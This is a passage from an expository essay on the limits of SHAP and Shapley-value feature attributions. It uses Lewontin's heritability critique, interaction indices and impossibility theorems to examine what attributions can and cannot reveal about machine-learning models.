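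Lewontin thought that researchers assumed additivity too readily. Some defended it as a first approximation, but an approximation around the population's average is still local. Others pointed to small interaction terms in their data, but data from a population that covers a narrow range of environments may not show interactions that appear elsewhere. He cited an experiment that raised fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genotypes survived poorly at all three, but for most, survival varied with temperature, and their rankings often changed. He suggested that researchers stop looking for better ways to estimate useless quantities.

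### Contributing and making a difference

The philosopher Elliott Sober separated two questions in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). The first is how much of Jane's height her genes and her environment each contributed. The second is which of the two made more difference to her height.

For some causes, it makes sense to ask how much each contributed to an effect. If gravity and electricity both act on a particle, each adds the same acceleration whether or not the other is present. But Jane would have no height if she lacked either genes or an environment, so Sober holds that the question has no answer in her case.

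The question about difference, whether Jane's height would have changed more with other genes or in another environment, does have an answer. She could have had many other genes and environments, so Sober's test weights them by how common they are in her population. The answer therefore depends on people who had no influence on how Jane grew. Sober accepted this, writing that "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be."

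We can apply the test to the 70 cm plant by changing one factor at a time. It would have been 40 cm shorter as strain B and 20 cm shorter in a cool field. If half the plants are strain B and 90% are in cool fields, the weighted differences are 20 cm for the strain and 18 cm for the field. If only 10% are strain B and half are in cool fields, the weighted differences are 4 cm for the strain and 10 cm for the field, so the field now makes more difference than the strain.

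Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, takes Sober to propose an analysis of variance on a table of the heights one individual would have had in different circumstances. A referee disputed this reading, and Northcott admits that Sober's text is not entirely clear. Whoever proposed it, the procedure can give bad advice. In one example, a farmer has an old strain of plant and an old greenhouse, and can afford to replace only one of them. The yields are:

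| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain would raise the farmer's yield by 4 and the new greenhouse would raise it by 2, so the farmer should buy the new strain. But both strains have an average yield of 5, while the greenhouses average 6 and 4, so the analysis of variance assigns all the credit to the greenhouse. It goes wrong because it includes the yield of 2 from making both changes, which the farmer cannot afford. This is not an objection to the version of Sober's test that changes one factor at a time, since that version never uses the yield from both changes.

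Northcott proposes measuring the strength of a cause C by

$$E(C_1\ \&\ W) - E(C_0\ \&\ W)$$

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is some alternative level, and W is the background conditions, which stay as constant as possible. This is the logic of a controlled experiment. It gives 4 for the new strain and 2 for the new greenhouse.

On this view, a cause has no single strength, because its strength depends on the alternative it is compared with. If Holmes shoots Moriarty, his shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody shooting, and 0 compared with Watson shooting instead. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) describes a farmer who can spend money on a better mix of either fertilisers or breeds. Depending on which mixes are available, the fertilisers would add 3 or 7.5 units to the average height and the breeds would add 2.5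 or 5. The farmer cannot tell which is the better purchase by analysing the current crop alone.

Northcott concludes that we can compare genes and environment even for an individual. One plant in his example is 145 cm tall. Compared with the other strains and fertilisers in the example, its strain made a difference of 7.5 cm and its fertiliser a difference of 45 cm. The comparison seems pointless if we instead compare the plant's genes with having no genes, and its environment with having none in which it could grow, because each then has a strength of 145 cm.

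These strengths are not shares of the plant's height, since 145 and 145 add up to twice the total. Northcott's formula lets us compare interacting causes, but it does not show that we can divide their effect among them, so Lewontin's objection to dividing it still stands.

### SHAP and the linear equation

SHAP closely follows the pattern that Lewontin criticised. It addresses why an output differs from an average rather than what produced the output. It measures every feature in units of output, and the attributions always add up to that difference. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, but it follows from the definitions.

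With two independent features, the match is exact. Suppose a model predicts a plant's height from its strain and field. The base value is μ. When the strain joins first, it changes the expected output by G − μ, and when the field joins first, it changes it by E − μ. The interaction is the rest of the deviation, and e is zero because the model's output is fixed once we know both features. The Shapley value adds half of the interaction to each feature's own term. The attributions for the 70 cm plant are therefore:

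| Population | Strain | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Half strain A, 10% in hot fields | +11 | +9 |
| Half strain A, half in hot fields | +15 | +5 |
| 90% strain A, half in hot fields | +3 | +9 |

With a single baseline, each marginal contribution in SHAP also compares a feature's actual value with an alternative while the other inputs stay fixed, as Northcott's formula requires. But averaging these contributions can hide what the farmer needs to know. Suppose the four combinations of strain and greenhouse are equally common, so the average yield is 5. For the farmer who has the old version of both, the strain gets −1 and the greenhouse gets 0, even though a new greenhouse would raise that farmer's yield from 4 to 6. The greenhouse gets 0 because old greenhouses have above-average yields overall but below-average yields with the old strain, and the two differences cancel out.

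### The match and the oxygen

Now take a model that outputs 1 if two features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and they equal 1 with frequencies p₁ and p₂. For a case in which both are 1, the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-p_1)(1+p_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-p_2)(1+p_1)$$

If both frequencies are 0.5, each feature gets 0.375. If the second feature's frequency rises to 0.9, the first gets 0.475 and the second gets only 0.075. The model and the case we are explaining have not changed, and changing either feature to 0 would still change the output from 1 to 0.

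The first feature could be striking a match and the second the presence of oxygen. A match lights only if there is enough oxygen, but people normally say that striking it caused the flame and treat the oxygen as a background condition. If oxygen is always present, it gets zero and the striking gets all the credit. In a sealed chamber, however, sparks might be present 99% of the time and oxygen only 1%. If a leak lets in oxygen and a fire starts, the oxygen gets 0.985 and the spark 0.005, and an investigator would also blame the leak.

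In these cases, attributions reproduce a familiar distinction between causes and background conditions because they measure how unusual each condition is as well as how the fire depends on it. The chemistry is the same in both places, and removing the oxygen would prevent the fire in both, so an attribution of zero doesn't mean that oxygen is irrelevant to someone designing a fire suppression system.

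The same thing can happen to a loan applicant. The first lender's applicant got +25 for a job and +20 for low debts when half of all applicants had low debts. Suppose the share with low debts rises to 90%, while half still have jobs. The base value rises to 57, and the same applicant now gets +29 for the job and +4 for low debts. Taking on large debts would still cut the score from 90 to 40, though the applicant might conclude from the +4 that debts hardly matter.

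Lewontin's exception for additive effects applies here too. In an additive model, a feature's attribution depends on the population's average, but the difference between two people's attributions for that feature does not. If a model adds 2 points for each year of employment, an applicant with five more years than another gets 10 more points attributed to employment, whatever the population.

### Can SHAP escape the objection?

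A defender of SHAP can reply that some questions ask for a comparison with a population. A fire investigator wants to know how the day of the fire differed from ordinary days, so it makes sense to ignore the oxygen that is always there. An applicant may want to know why their score was higher than most people's. If the lender states the reference population, that population's influence on the attributions is part of the answer.

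Some researchers defend heritability in a similar way. In *Heritability*, Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) regard dependence on the population as a feature of their definition, because heritability is a concept from population genetics. In *Heritability and Causality* (2022, first published in 1993), Sesardic argues that critics greatly exaggerate the problems that interaction and dependence on a population pose for genetic explanations. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) suggests that Lewontin and Sesardic disagree partly because their purposes and their concepts of genetic causation differ.

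This is a good reply if the user has asked about a population and knows which one the software used. A waterfall plot shows the base value, but we can't tell from the number 45 whose scores the lender averaged. The reply also doesn't justify treating the bars as a description of how the model works in general.

Another reply is that models are easier to study than organisms. Lewontin thought the norm of reaction for complex human traits was impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. We can run a model on any input, however, and its norm of reaction is its output for every possible input. For the first lender, that is four scores.

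This removes a practical obstacle, but it also weakens the case for attributions. Geneticists analysed variance partly because they could not observe what they wanted to know. If a model is small, we can read the whole table and have no need to divide anything. A model with hundreds of features has a table too large to read, so we need some summary, but we could choose one that shows how the output responds to a change, such as the score the applicant would get with large debts.

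### Heritability and counterfactual explainability

Recent work uses heritability as a model for explanation. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, start by imagining that a person has a non-identical twin who grows up in exactly the same environment. The twin's genes are a fresh random draw from the population. They measure the importance of genes by how much the twins differ:

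$$\xi(G) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(Y(G,E) - Y(G',E)\right)}{2\operatorname{Var}\left(Y(G,E)\right)}$$

Here G′ is the twin's genes and Y(G, E) is the trait that a person with genes G would have in environment E. The result is 0 if changing the genes never changes the trait, and 1 if the twins are no more alike than strangers. We can measure the environment's importance by instead giving the twins the same genes and different environments. Gao and Zhao call the general measure "counterfactual explainability".

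In the plant population with equal numbers of each strain and half the plants in hot fields, the analysis of variance attributes none of the variance to the field. But the field's counterfactual explainability is 50%, because moving a plant from a cool field to a hot one always changes its height. The strain's is 100%. The two add up to 150% because each includes the interaction, which accounts for half the variance. Gao and Zhao report the interaction separately, so they do not have to divide it between the causes.

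When causes affect one another, the method also needs a causal graph. It redraws only the part of a cause that earlier causes do not determine, and follows the change through the graph. For example, if one online video is an exact copy of another, the two predict any outcome equally well, but the original gets all the credit. The results therefore depend on the graph, as they do with causal Shapley values.

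Gao and Zhao applied the method to the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018, using sex, race and education. They assumed that sex and race can affect education, and that all three can affect income. For people aged 40 to 44 in 1994, sex explained about 6% of the variance in the logarithm of income and education about 9%. About 2 percentage points of each figure came from the interaction between sex and education. Race explained almost none of the variance in any age group.

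They also compared these results with Shapley values. If sex is the only feature, its Shapley value in this calculation is the same 6%. If we add education, the Shapley value of sex falls to about 5%, because half of the interaction goes to education. The counterfactual explainability of sex does not depend on whether education is in the graph, since education is only one of the routes by which sex affects income.

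However, these figures rely on the strong assumption that each person would have had the same income rank among comparable people if their sex had been different. A woman at the 70th percentile among comparable women, for instance, would have been at the 70th percentile among comparable men. Without that assumption, the 1994 data show only that sex explained somewhere between 6% and 97% of the variance for that age group.

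In *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, Zhao (2026) presents this work and the paper by Lei and colleagues as one project, which began with the question of whether a variable's importance has a good causal measure. Lei and colleagues apply the twin comparison to genetics. They show that the usual measures of heritability can be zero for a gene that raises a trait in some environments and lowers it in others, while their own measure is positive. But they can generally calculate only upper and lower bounds on it, because nobody can observe the same person with two sets of genes. They call heritability "just one number" that gives limited information about nature and nurture.

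We can avoid this last difficulty with a machine-learning model, because we can change one input, leave the others alone and run the model again. But counterfactual explainability still depends on the population. In the example of the match and the oxygen, it is 67% for each if the match is struck half the time and oxygen is present half the time. If oxygen is instead present 90% of the time, the figures are 91% for striking the match and 18% for the oxygen.

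## How the Shapley value divides an interaction

When features interact, the Shapley value divides the interaction equally among them. We can state this exactly with the Harsanyi dividends from the proof of Shapley's theorem.

A coalition's dividend m(S) is the part of its worth that appears only when all its members are present. The empty coalition's dividend is the base value. In general, the dividend is

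$$m(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

which mathematicians call the Möbius transform. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Take the model from the example of the match and the oxygen, with two coins as its features. It outputs 1 only if both show 1, so we can call it AND. If the coins are fair and independent and both show 1, the dividends are:

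| Features present | v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First coin | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second coin | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1/4 |

Each coin gets its own 1/4 and half of the joint 1/4, which makes 3/8.

### What the equal split corresponds to

We can find each coin's own quarter by setting that coin to 1 and letting the other vary, which raises the average output from 1/4 to 1/2. We can find the joint quarter by comparing how much the second coin adds in two cases. Setting it to 1 adds 1/4 to the average output if the first coin varies, but 1/2 if the first coin already shows 1.

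If we take away either coin, this whole extra quarter disappears, so no experiment on the model would show that half of it belongs to each coin. The equal split comes only from the symmetry axiom.

The shares also depend on how many conditions we list, as with the payslip on the lender's form. In *Variable importance and explainable AI*, the statistician Art Owen (2022) asks which condition was the most causal in the Tenerife airport disaster, which might not have happened without fog, crowding, extra fuel, distractions and communication problems. If the accident required all five, and we compare it with a day that had none of them, the only dividend belongs to the whole group and each condition gets a fifth. If an investigator then lists a sixth necessary condition, every share falls to a sixth, although nothing about the accident has changed.

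### Two models with the same chart

Maria would get the same attributions at two hospitals with different recovery rates. AND has a similar look-alike, an additive model:

$$g = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac34 x_1 + \tfrac34 x_2$$

| Coins | AND | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When both coins show 1, the two models have the same base value, the same output and the same attributions (3/8 for each coin), so their charts are identical. But if we change the second coin to 0, the output falls to 1/4 in g and to 0 in AND.

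We could reproduce almost any chart of Shapley values with an additive model whose terms match the bars. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that we cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. A feature can even get a value of zero while taking part in several interactions, because interactions with different signs can cancel.

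*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measured how often features with similar attributions behave differently. Oh calculates two effects for each feature. The standalone effect is the average change in output when we put the feature's value into background cases. The in-context effect is the average change when we restore the feature's value to the case itself, after replacing it with background values. With two features, the interventional Shapley value is the average of these two effects. In AND, each coin has a standalone effect of 1/4 and an in-context effect of 1/2, so Oh's method labels it "amplified". In g, both effects are 3/8, and the label is "standalone".

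Oh applied the method to eight real datasets and six families of models. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45–57% got different labels. The labels depend on a threshold for what counts as a relevant effect, but the result suggests that look-alikes are common in practice.

### Interaction as a share of variance

Statisticians have a similar way of separating interactions, called functional analysis of variance. It splits a function of independent inputs into an average, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on. Every term except the average has a mean of zero. For AND, the result is

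$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

When both coins show 1, each of the four terms equals 1/4, and these values are the dividends. Whenever the features are independent, the dividends for a case are the values of these terms for that case.

We can also ask how much each term contributes to the variance of the output across all cases. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) note that we can use Shapley values for either question, depending on the value function. For variance, a coalition's worth is the variance that its features explain.

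In AND, each coin's own term accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. Sobol indices, a standard tool for studying computer models, measure a feature's importance in two ways. The lower index counts only the feature's own term, and the upper index counts every term that includes the feature. Each coin has a lower index of 1/3 and an upper index of 2/3, so the lower indices add up to less than the total variance and the upper indices to more. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, say that neither index deals adequately with interactions, which is why Owen proposed a Shapley version whose values add up to the total variance. This version splits each term's variance equally among the term's features, so each coin gets 1/2.

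*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows that when inputs are independent, a feature's Shapley share lies between its two Sobol indices. Each coin's Shapley share is 1/2 in both AND and g, so the share doesn't show that only AND has an interaction. The Sobol indices do show this, because a coin's two indices differ in AND but are both 1/2 in g. *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) defines a separate measure for interactions. With two causally independent inputs, this measure is zero if and only if the model is additive. It is 1/3 for AND and 0 for g.

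Owen and Prieur argue for Shapley shares mainly because of how they handle dependent inputs. One extension of functional analysis of variance to such inputs fails if the data have "holes", which are combinations of values that never occur, such as male and pregnant in hospital records. It can also give a feature negative importance, so that a feature the model uses ranks below one it ignores. Shapley shares of variance exist even when there are holes, and they are never negative. But, like observational attributions, they can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

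### Explanations of higher order

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of functions that each use only one feature. The functions can be curved, so a GAM can represent, for example, a risk that is high for both the very young and the very old. A GAM of order 2 can also include functions of two features, and a GAM of order n can include functions of up to n features.

Bordt and von Luxburg define a matching series of explanations called n-Shapley values. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2 they assign a number to each feature and each pair. When n equals the number of features, they are the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with the interventional value function, n-Shapley values exactly recover the terms of any GAM of order n or less. Ordinary Shapley values therefore describe g fully, but a full description of AND requires n = 2.

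With the observational value function, the result requires independent features. In the earlier example, the model copies the first coin and ignores the second, the coins match 90% of the time, and both show 1. The observational dividends are 0.5 for the first coin, 0.4 for the second and −0.4 for the pair. The pair's dividend is negative even though the model contains no interaction, because the coins carry overlapping information that we would otherwise count twice.

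### Rival rules for interactions

If a model has larger interactions than we want to report, we have to put them somewhere. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use the example of a model that adds 1 for each of three features present, and a further amount if all three are present. Suppose the further amount is 12, so the output is 15 with all three features and 0 with none. If we report only single features and pairs, the main proposals give:

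| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| n-Shapley values | −1 | 6 | 15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 6 | 15 |

All four satisfy versions of additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom. They differ in what else they require.

The Shapley interaction index follows a recursive axiom: a pair's interaction must equal one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. Here those values are 7 and 1, so each pair gets 6. Each feature also keeps its ordinary Shapley value of 5. These already add up to 15, so the index violates efficiency.

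n-Shapley values restore the total by subtracting half of each pair's number from each of its members, which leaves 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues' formula for the same adjustment gives −3, but this must be a slip, because the total would then be 9.

The Shapley-Taylor index keeps efficiency and adds an "interaction distribution" axiom. If an interaction involves more features than the largest groups we report, only groups of that largest size can receive credit for it. Here the index gives each feature its own dividend of 1 and divides the 12 among the three pairs.

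Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than Shapley's. They instead choose the numbers that best reproduce the worth of every coalition while matching the empty and full coalitions exactly. In this example, Faith-Shap gives −2 + 6 = 4 for a coalition of two features, whose true worth is 2, and −1 for a single feature, whose true worth is 1. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but gives 6 for two. Faith-Shap has the smaller total squared error, but it gives a negative number to a feature that always raises the output.

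The indices can also give the same interaction different signs. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses some output through lack of cooperation. If the expected loss is 0.1 per pair, a pair's interaction is about −0.09 under Faith-Shap, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor. The extra effect of two people working together is +1.9 when nobody else has joined, −1.1 when one other person has, and −0.1 in larger groups. Each index averages these figures with different weights, so a pair's number has the same problem as a single feature's attribution.

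Even an undisputed interaction value can be ambiguous. Oh compares OR when both coins show 1 with AND when only the first does. In both cases the pair's dividend is −1/4, because the first coin's 1 would raise the expected output on its own but makes no difference once the second coin is known. The second coin already guarantees an output of 1 in OR and rules it out in AND. On test functions, interaction values alone never distinguished these two situations, while Oh's labels identified them about three quarters of the time. The second coin's own dividend, which is +1/4 in OR and −1/4 in AND, also distinguishes them.

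### How many terms real models need

Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction in four kinds of classifier on four datasets and found that it varied widely. Their measure was the average number of features per term, with larger terms counting for more. GAMs without interactions were fairly accurate, although on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case from the most similar training cases, had very high interaction but were usually less accurate than the GAMs. Some of the interaction in a trained model may therefore come from the learning method rather than the problem.

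*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that neural additive models, which are GAMs built from neural networks, become significantly more accurate when they include interactions.

Pairwise interactions often capture much of what single-feature attributions miss. In the paper introducing the *shapiq* software package, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) tested how well explanations of each order reproduce the worth of all coalitions. Adding pairwise interactions to Shapley values greatly improved the fit in a range of applications, but higher orders were necessary where interactions among larger groups dominated. Explanations of single predictions involved lower-order interactions than data valuation, which divides a model's accuracy among its training examples.

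The direction of an interaction can also be informative. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes, meaning that the two features together changed the price by less than the sum of their separate effects. They think this was because the features were correlated.

Interactions among many features are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg used checkerboard patterns, in which every feature interacts with all the others. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. With seven features, they could reliably detect the interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. When they used too few samples, the estimates also showed false interactions among fewer features.

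Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) offer a faster method, ProxySHAP, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions, trains decision trees to predict their worth, and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It can then use the trees' errors to correct the result. Across 54 datasets, it was more accurate than the previous best methods with both small and large samples. But the correction becomes noisier for larger groups of features. For interactions among k of n features, the bound on its variance is proportional to n^(k−1), so with 30 features the bound is 30 times larger for triples than for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. For groups larger than pairs, it helped mainly when there were few features.

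Even when the estimates are exact, the list of interactions soon becomes long. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Muschalik and colleagues warn that showing people many interactions may overload them and lead them to misread the explanation.

### Do unsplit interactions answer Lewontin?

Lewontin objected to dividing the joint effect of interacting causes into shares. Reporting the dividends avoids this division. The dividends for AND are 1/4 for each coin and 1/4 for the pair, while those for g are 3/8 for each coin and zero for the pair, so the charts for AND and g differ.

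But the equation that Lewontin criticised already had a separate interaction term. With two independent features, the dividends are the terms of that equation, so they depend on the population in the same way. Suppose both coins show 1 in the AND model, and we change only how often each coin shows 1 in the background:

| Frequency of 1s | Base value | Each coin | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
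| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The model and the case are the same in every row, but the interaction ranges from most of the output to almost none.

A single fixed baseline removes this dependence on the population. If we compare two 1s with a baseline of two 0s, the pair's dividend is 1 and each coin's is 0. With yes-or-no features and a baseline that differs from the case on every feature, the full list of dividends also determines the model's output for every input, which is its norm of reaction. But the list is as long as the table of outputs and usually harder to read. For example, a majority vote among three features has a dividend of 1 for each pair and −2 for all three, but "at least two out of three" explains the vote much better.

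Bordt and von Luxburg make a similar point about nearest-neighbour classifiers. The dividends of these classifiers are complicated, but we can explain a decision by showing the training cases behind it.

Reporting interactions is therefore an improvement when a few small groups of features account for nearly all of the output, because the terms then give a readable approximation to the norm of reaction. When larger interactions matter, keeping the list short means dividing them among pairs, and Lewontin's objection applies to the pairs' shares as it did to the shares of single features.

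Another option is to avoid dividing the output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* computes explanations that are "sufficient", meaning that the listed feature values guarantee the model's classification, and "minimal", meaning that removing any of them would break that guarantee. In the AND model, the explanation must list both coins when both show 1, but the second coin's 0 is enough when only the first shows 1.

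## What can be inferred from an attribution

An attribution of zero does not mean that changing the feature would leave the output alone. Take a model whose features are two fair, independent coins:

| First coin | Second coin | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

The average output is 1. When both coins show 1, the output is also 1, and both attributions are 0. If we know only that one coin shows 1, the expected output is 0.5, so each coin subtracts 0.5 when it is added first and adds 0.5 when it is added second. Yet changing either coin alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, and changing both raises it to 3.

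A model that outputs 1 for every input would have the same chart, so we cannot tell from the two zeros whether the output depends on both coins or on neither. Using a single baseline does not solve the problem. With a baseline of two 0s, each coin gets −1, which suggests that its value of 1 lowers the output, but changing that coin alone to 0 also lowers the output.

Some researchers interpret a Shapley value near zero as evidence that a feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials whose authors concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trials' survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can be as unreliable as guessing.

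### Two behaviours, one attribution

Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is the efficiency axiom applied to a model. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties. Observational attributions lack linearity when features are correlated, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, although the two attributions above are also zero under the observational method.

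The task is to work out what happens to the output if we move one feature a limited distance from its present value. Suppose we want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and we have some rule for deciding this from the attribution. Let a be the rule's chance of being right about the rising model on which it does worst, and b its chance of being right about the falling model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

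$$a + b \leq 1$$

Flipping a coin gives a = b = 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives a = 1 and b = 0, so no rule beats these guesses. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as changing and staying constant.

The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously and a background that includes some values outside the range in question. The class of models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in either way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

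The proof constructs models that behave differently near the case being explained but give the same attribution. Suppose a score depends only on years of employment, which are spread evenly between 0 and 20 among applicants, and someone with 10 years scores 50. In one model, the score rises by 2 points a year between 9 and 11 years, and in another it falls by 2 points a year. Applicants in this range make up a tenth of all applicants and average 50 in both models. If the other applicants average about 38.9, the overall average is 40, and the 10-year applicant's employment gets an attribution of +10 in both models. Changing the other applicants' scores could produce any other attribution without changing either model between 9 and 11 years.

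Narrowing the range does not help, because the attribution still depends on scores far outside it. The gradient, the slope of the output at the applicant's own value, does not have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes but can fail for larger ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how common the bad cases are, since a worst-case theorem might matter little if such cases were rare. They used the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a follows a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a range of backgrounds, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

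### The experiments and direct testing

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. They then checked whether attributions could predict if the output would rise or fall, or if it would vary unusually much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

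The test of direction somewhat understated how well SHAP can perform. It treated a high attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, a below-average value with a negative coefficient also gets a positive attribution, so a careful reader would first check whether the value was above or below average. The theorem does not depend on this choice of rule, because it covers every rule, including those that use the feature's value and the background.

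A more direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose we can move a feature by up to δ, we care about changes in output of at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

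and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, we can find out whether a 5% change in one feature moves the output by 1%. Five trials detect this with a probability of 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features we vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detection with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs. But KernelSHAP can need about 100,000 runs to go through every coalition of ten features with 100 background rows, and we still can't answer the question from the resulting attributions.

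### Are real models simpler than the theorem allows?

The theorem assumes that we can rule out very few models in advance. Training might produce only models from a small, well-behaved part of the class, and attributions could then be more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their proof does not exclude this, so they ran experiments on trained networks. They suspect that gradients did better on tabular data than on images because the networks trained on tabular data were simpler.

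Some simplifying assumptions about a model let us infer more from its attributions than others. If we know that a model is linear, we can recover a feature's coefficient exactly by dividing its attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Knowing that the output changes gradually is not enough, because the theorem still holds for models with a limit on their slope. Knowing that the features do not interact is not enough either, since the two employment models have identical attributions even though each has only one feature and therefore no interactions.

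If the model had no interactions between features, attributions for many applicants would reveal the difference, because they would trace the whole curve of scores against years of employment. Bordt and von Luxburg's result on generalized additive models guarantees this. But von Luxburg pointed out in a talk, summarised by Jessica on a statistics blog, that such guarantees apply to simple models, which need explaining least. For a deep network with many features, each attribution averages over a vast number of interactions.

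*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that attribute the output to groups of features instead of single ones.

### Features that guarantee the output

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have published examples of models in which SHAP assigns credit to features they call irrelevant and none to a relevant one. Under their logic-based definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed.

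*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes a classifier that uses three features to sort cases into classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. Whenever the first feature is 1, the class is 1, so only the first feature is relevant for such a case. Yet in the paper's example, the first feature's attribution is 0, while the other two features have attributions of 0.083 and −0.5.

It is easy to object that class numbers are only labels, so averaging them makes no sense. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, therefore give an example in which the outputs are quantities:

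| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75. When both features are 1, the first feature's value guarantees an output of 1. That feature adds 0.25 if it is added first and subtracts 0.25 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so it gets all the credit, which is 0.25. Later examples by the same researchers have continuous features and outputs that change smoothly.

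These examples work the same way as the employment models. The researchers choose outputs for cases unlike the one they are explaining, so that the averages produce a misleading attribution.

Logical relevance is only one notion of relevance, however, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability* calls scores "misleading" exactly when they conflict with it. The second feature in the table is irrelevant by this definition, but it determines whether changing the first feature would raise the output to 1.5 or lower it to −0.5, so anyone considering that change would want to know its value. It is also evidence about the output for someone who has not seen the first feature. These are reasons to give it some credit. The first feature's score of zero is harder to defend, because changing that feature always changes the output.

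### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value but replace the value function. In one of their proposals, a coalition of features is worth 1 if the values of those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. A feature's score is then the share of feature orderings in which adding it completes a sufficient set. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley-Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

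In the last table, the corrected scores are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. In the coin example at the start, only the two coins together guarantee an output of 1, so each gets 0.5 instead of 0. The definition also gives John Jones's sex a score of 1 and his birth control pills a score of 0, as Salmon wanted.

For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. If differences of up to 5 percentage points are ignored, the pills alone also guarantee Jones's prediction, since women who take them have a predicted chance of only 4%, so his sex and his pills get 0.5 each.

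The corrected scores are never negative, and they don't show how far a feature moves the output. If a linear model's output must match exactly, only the full set of features it uses is sufficient to guarantee that, so each of them gets the same score, however small its coefficient. The scores are better suited to questions about what guarantees a classification than to questions about the size of an effect.

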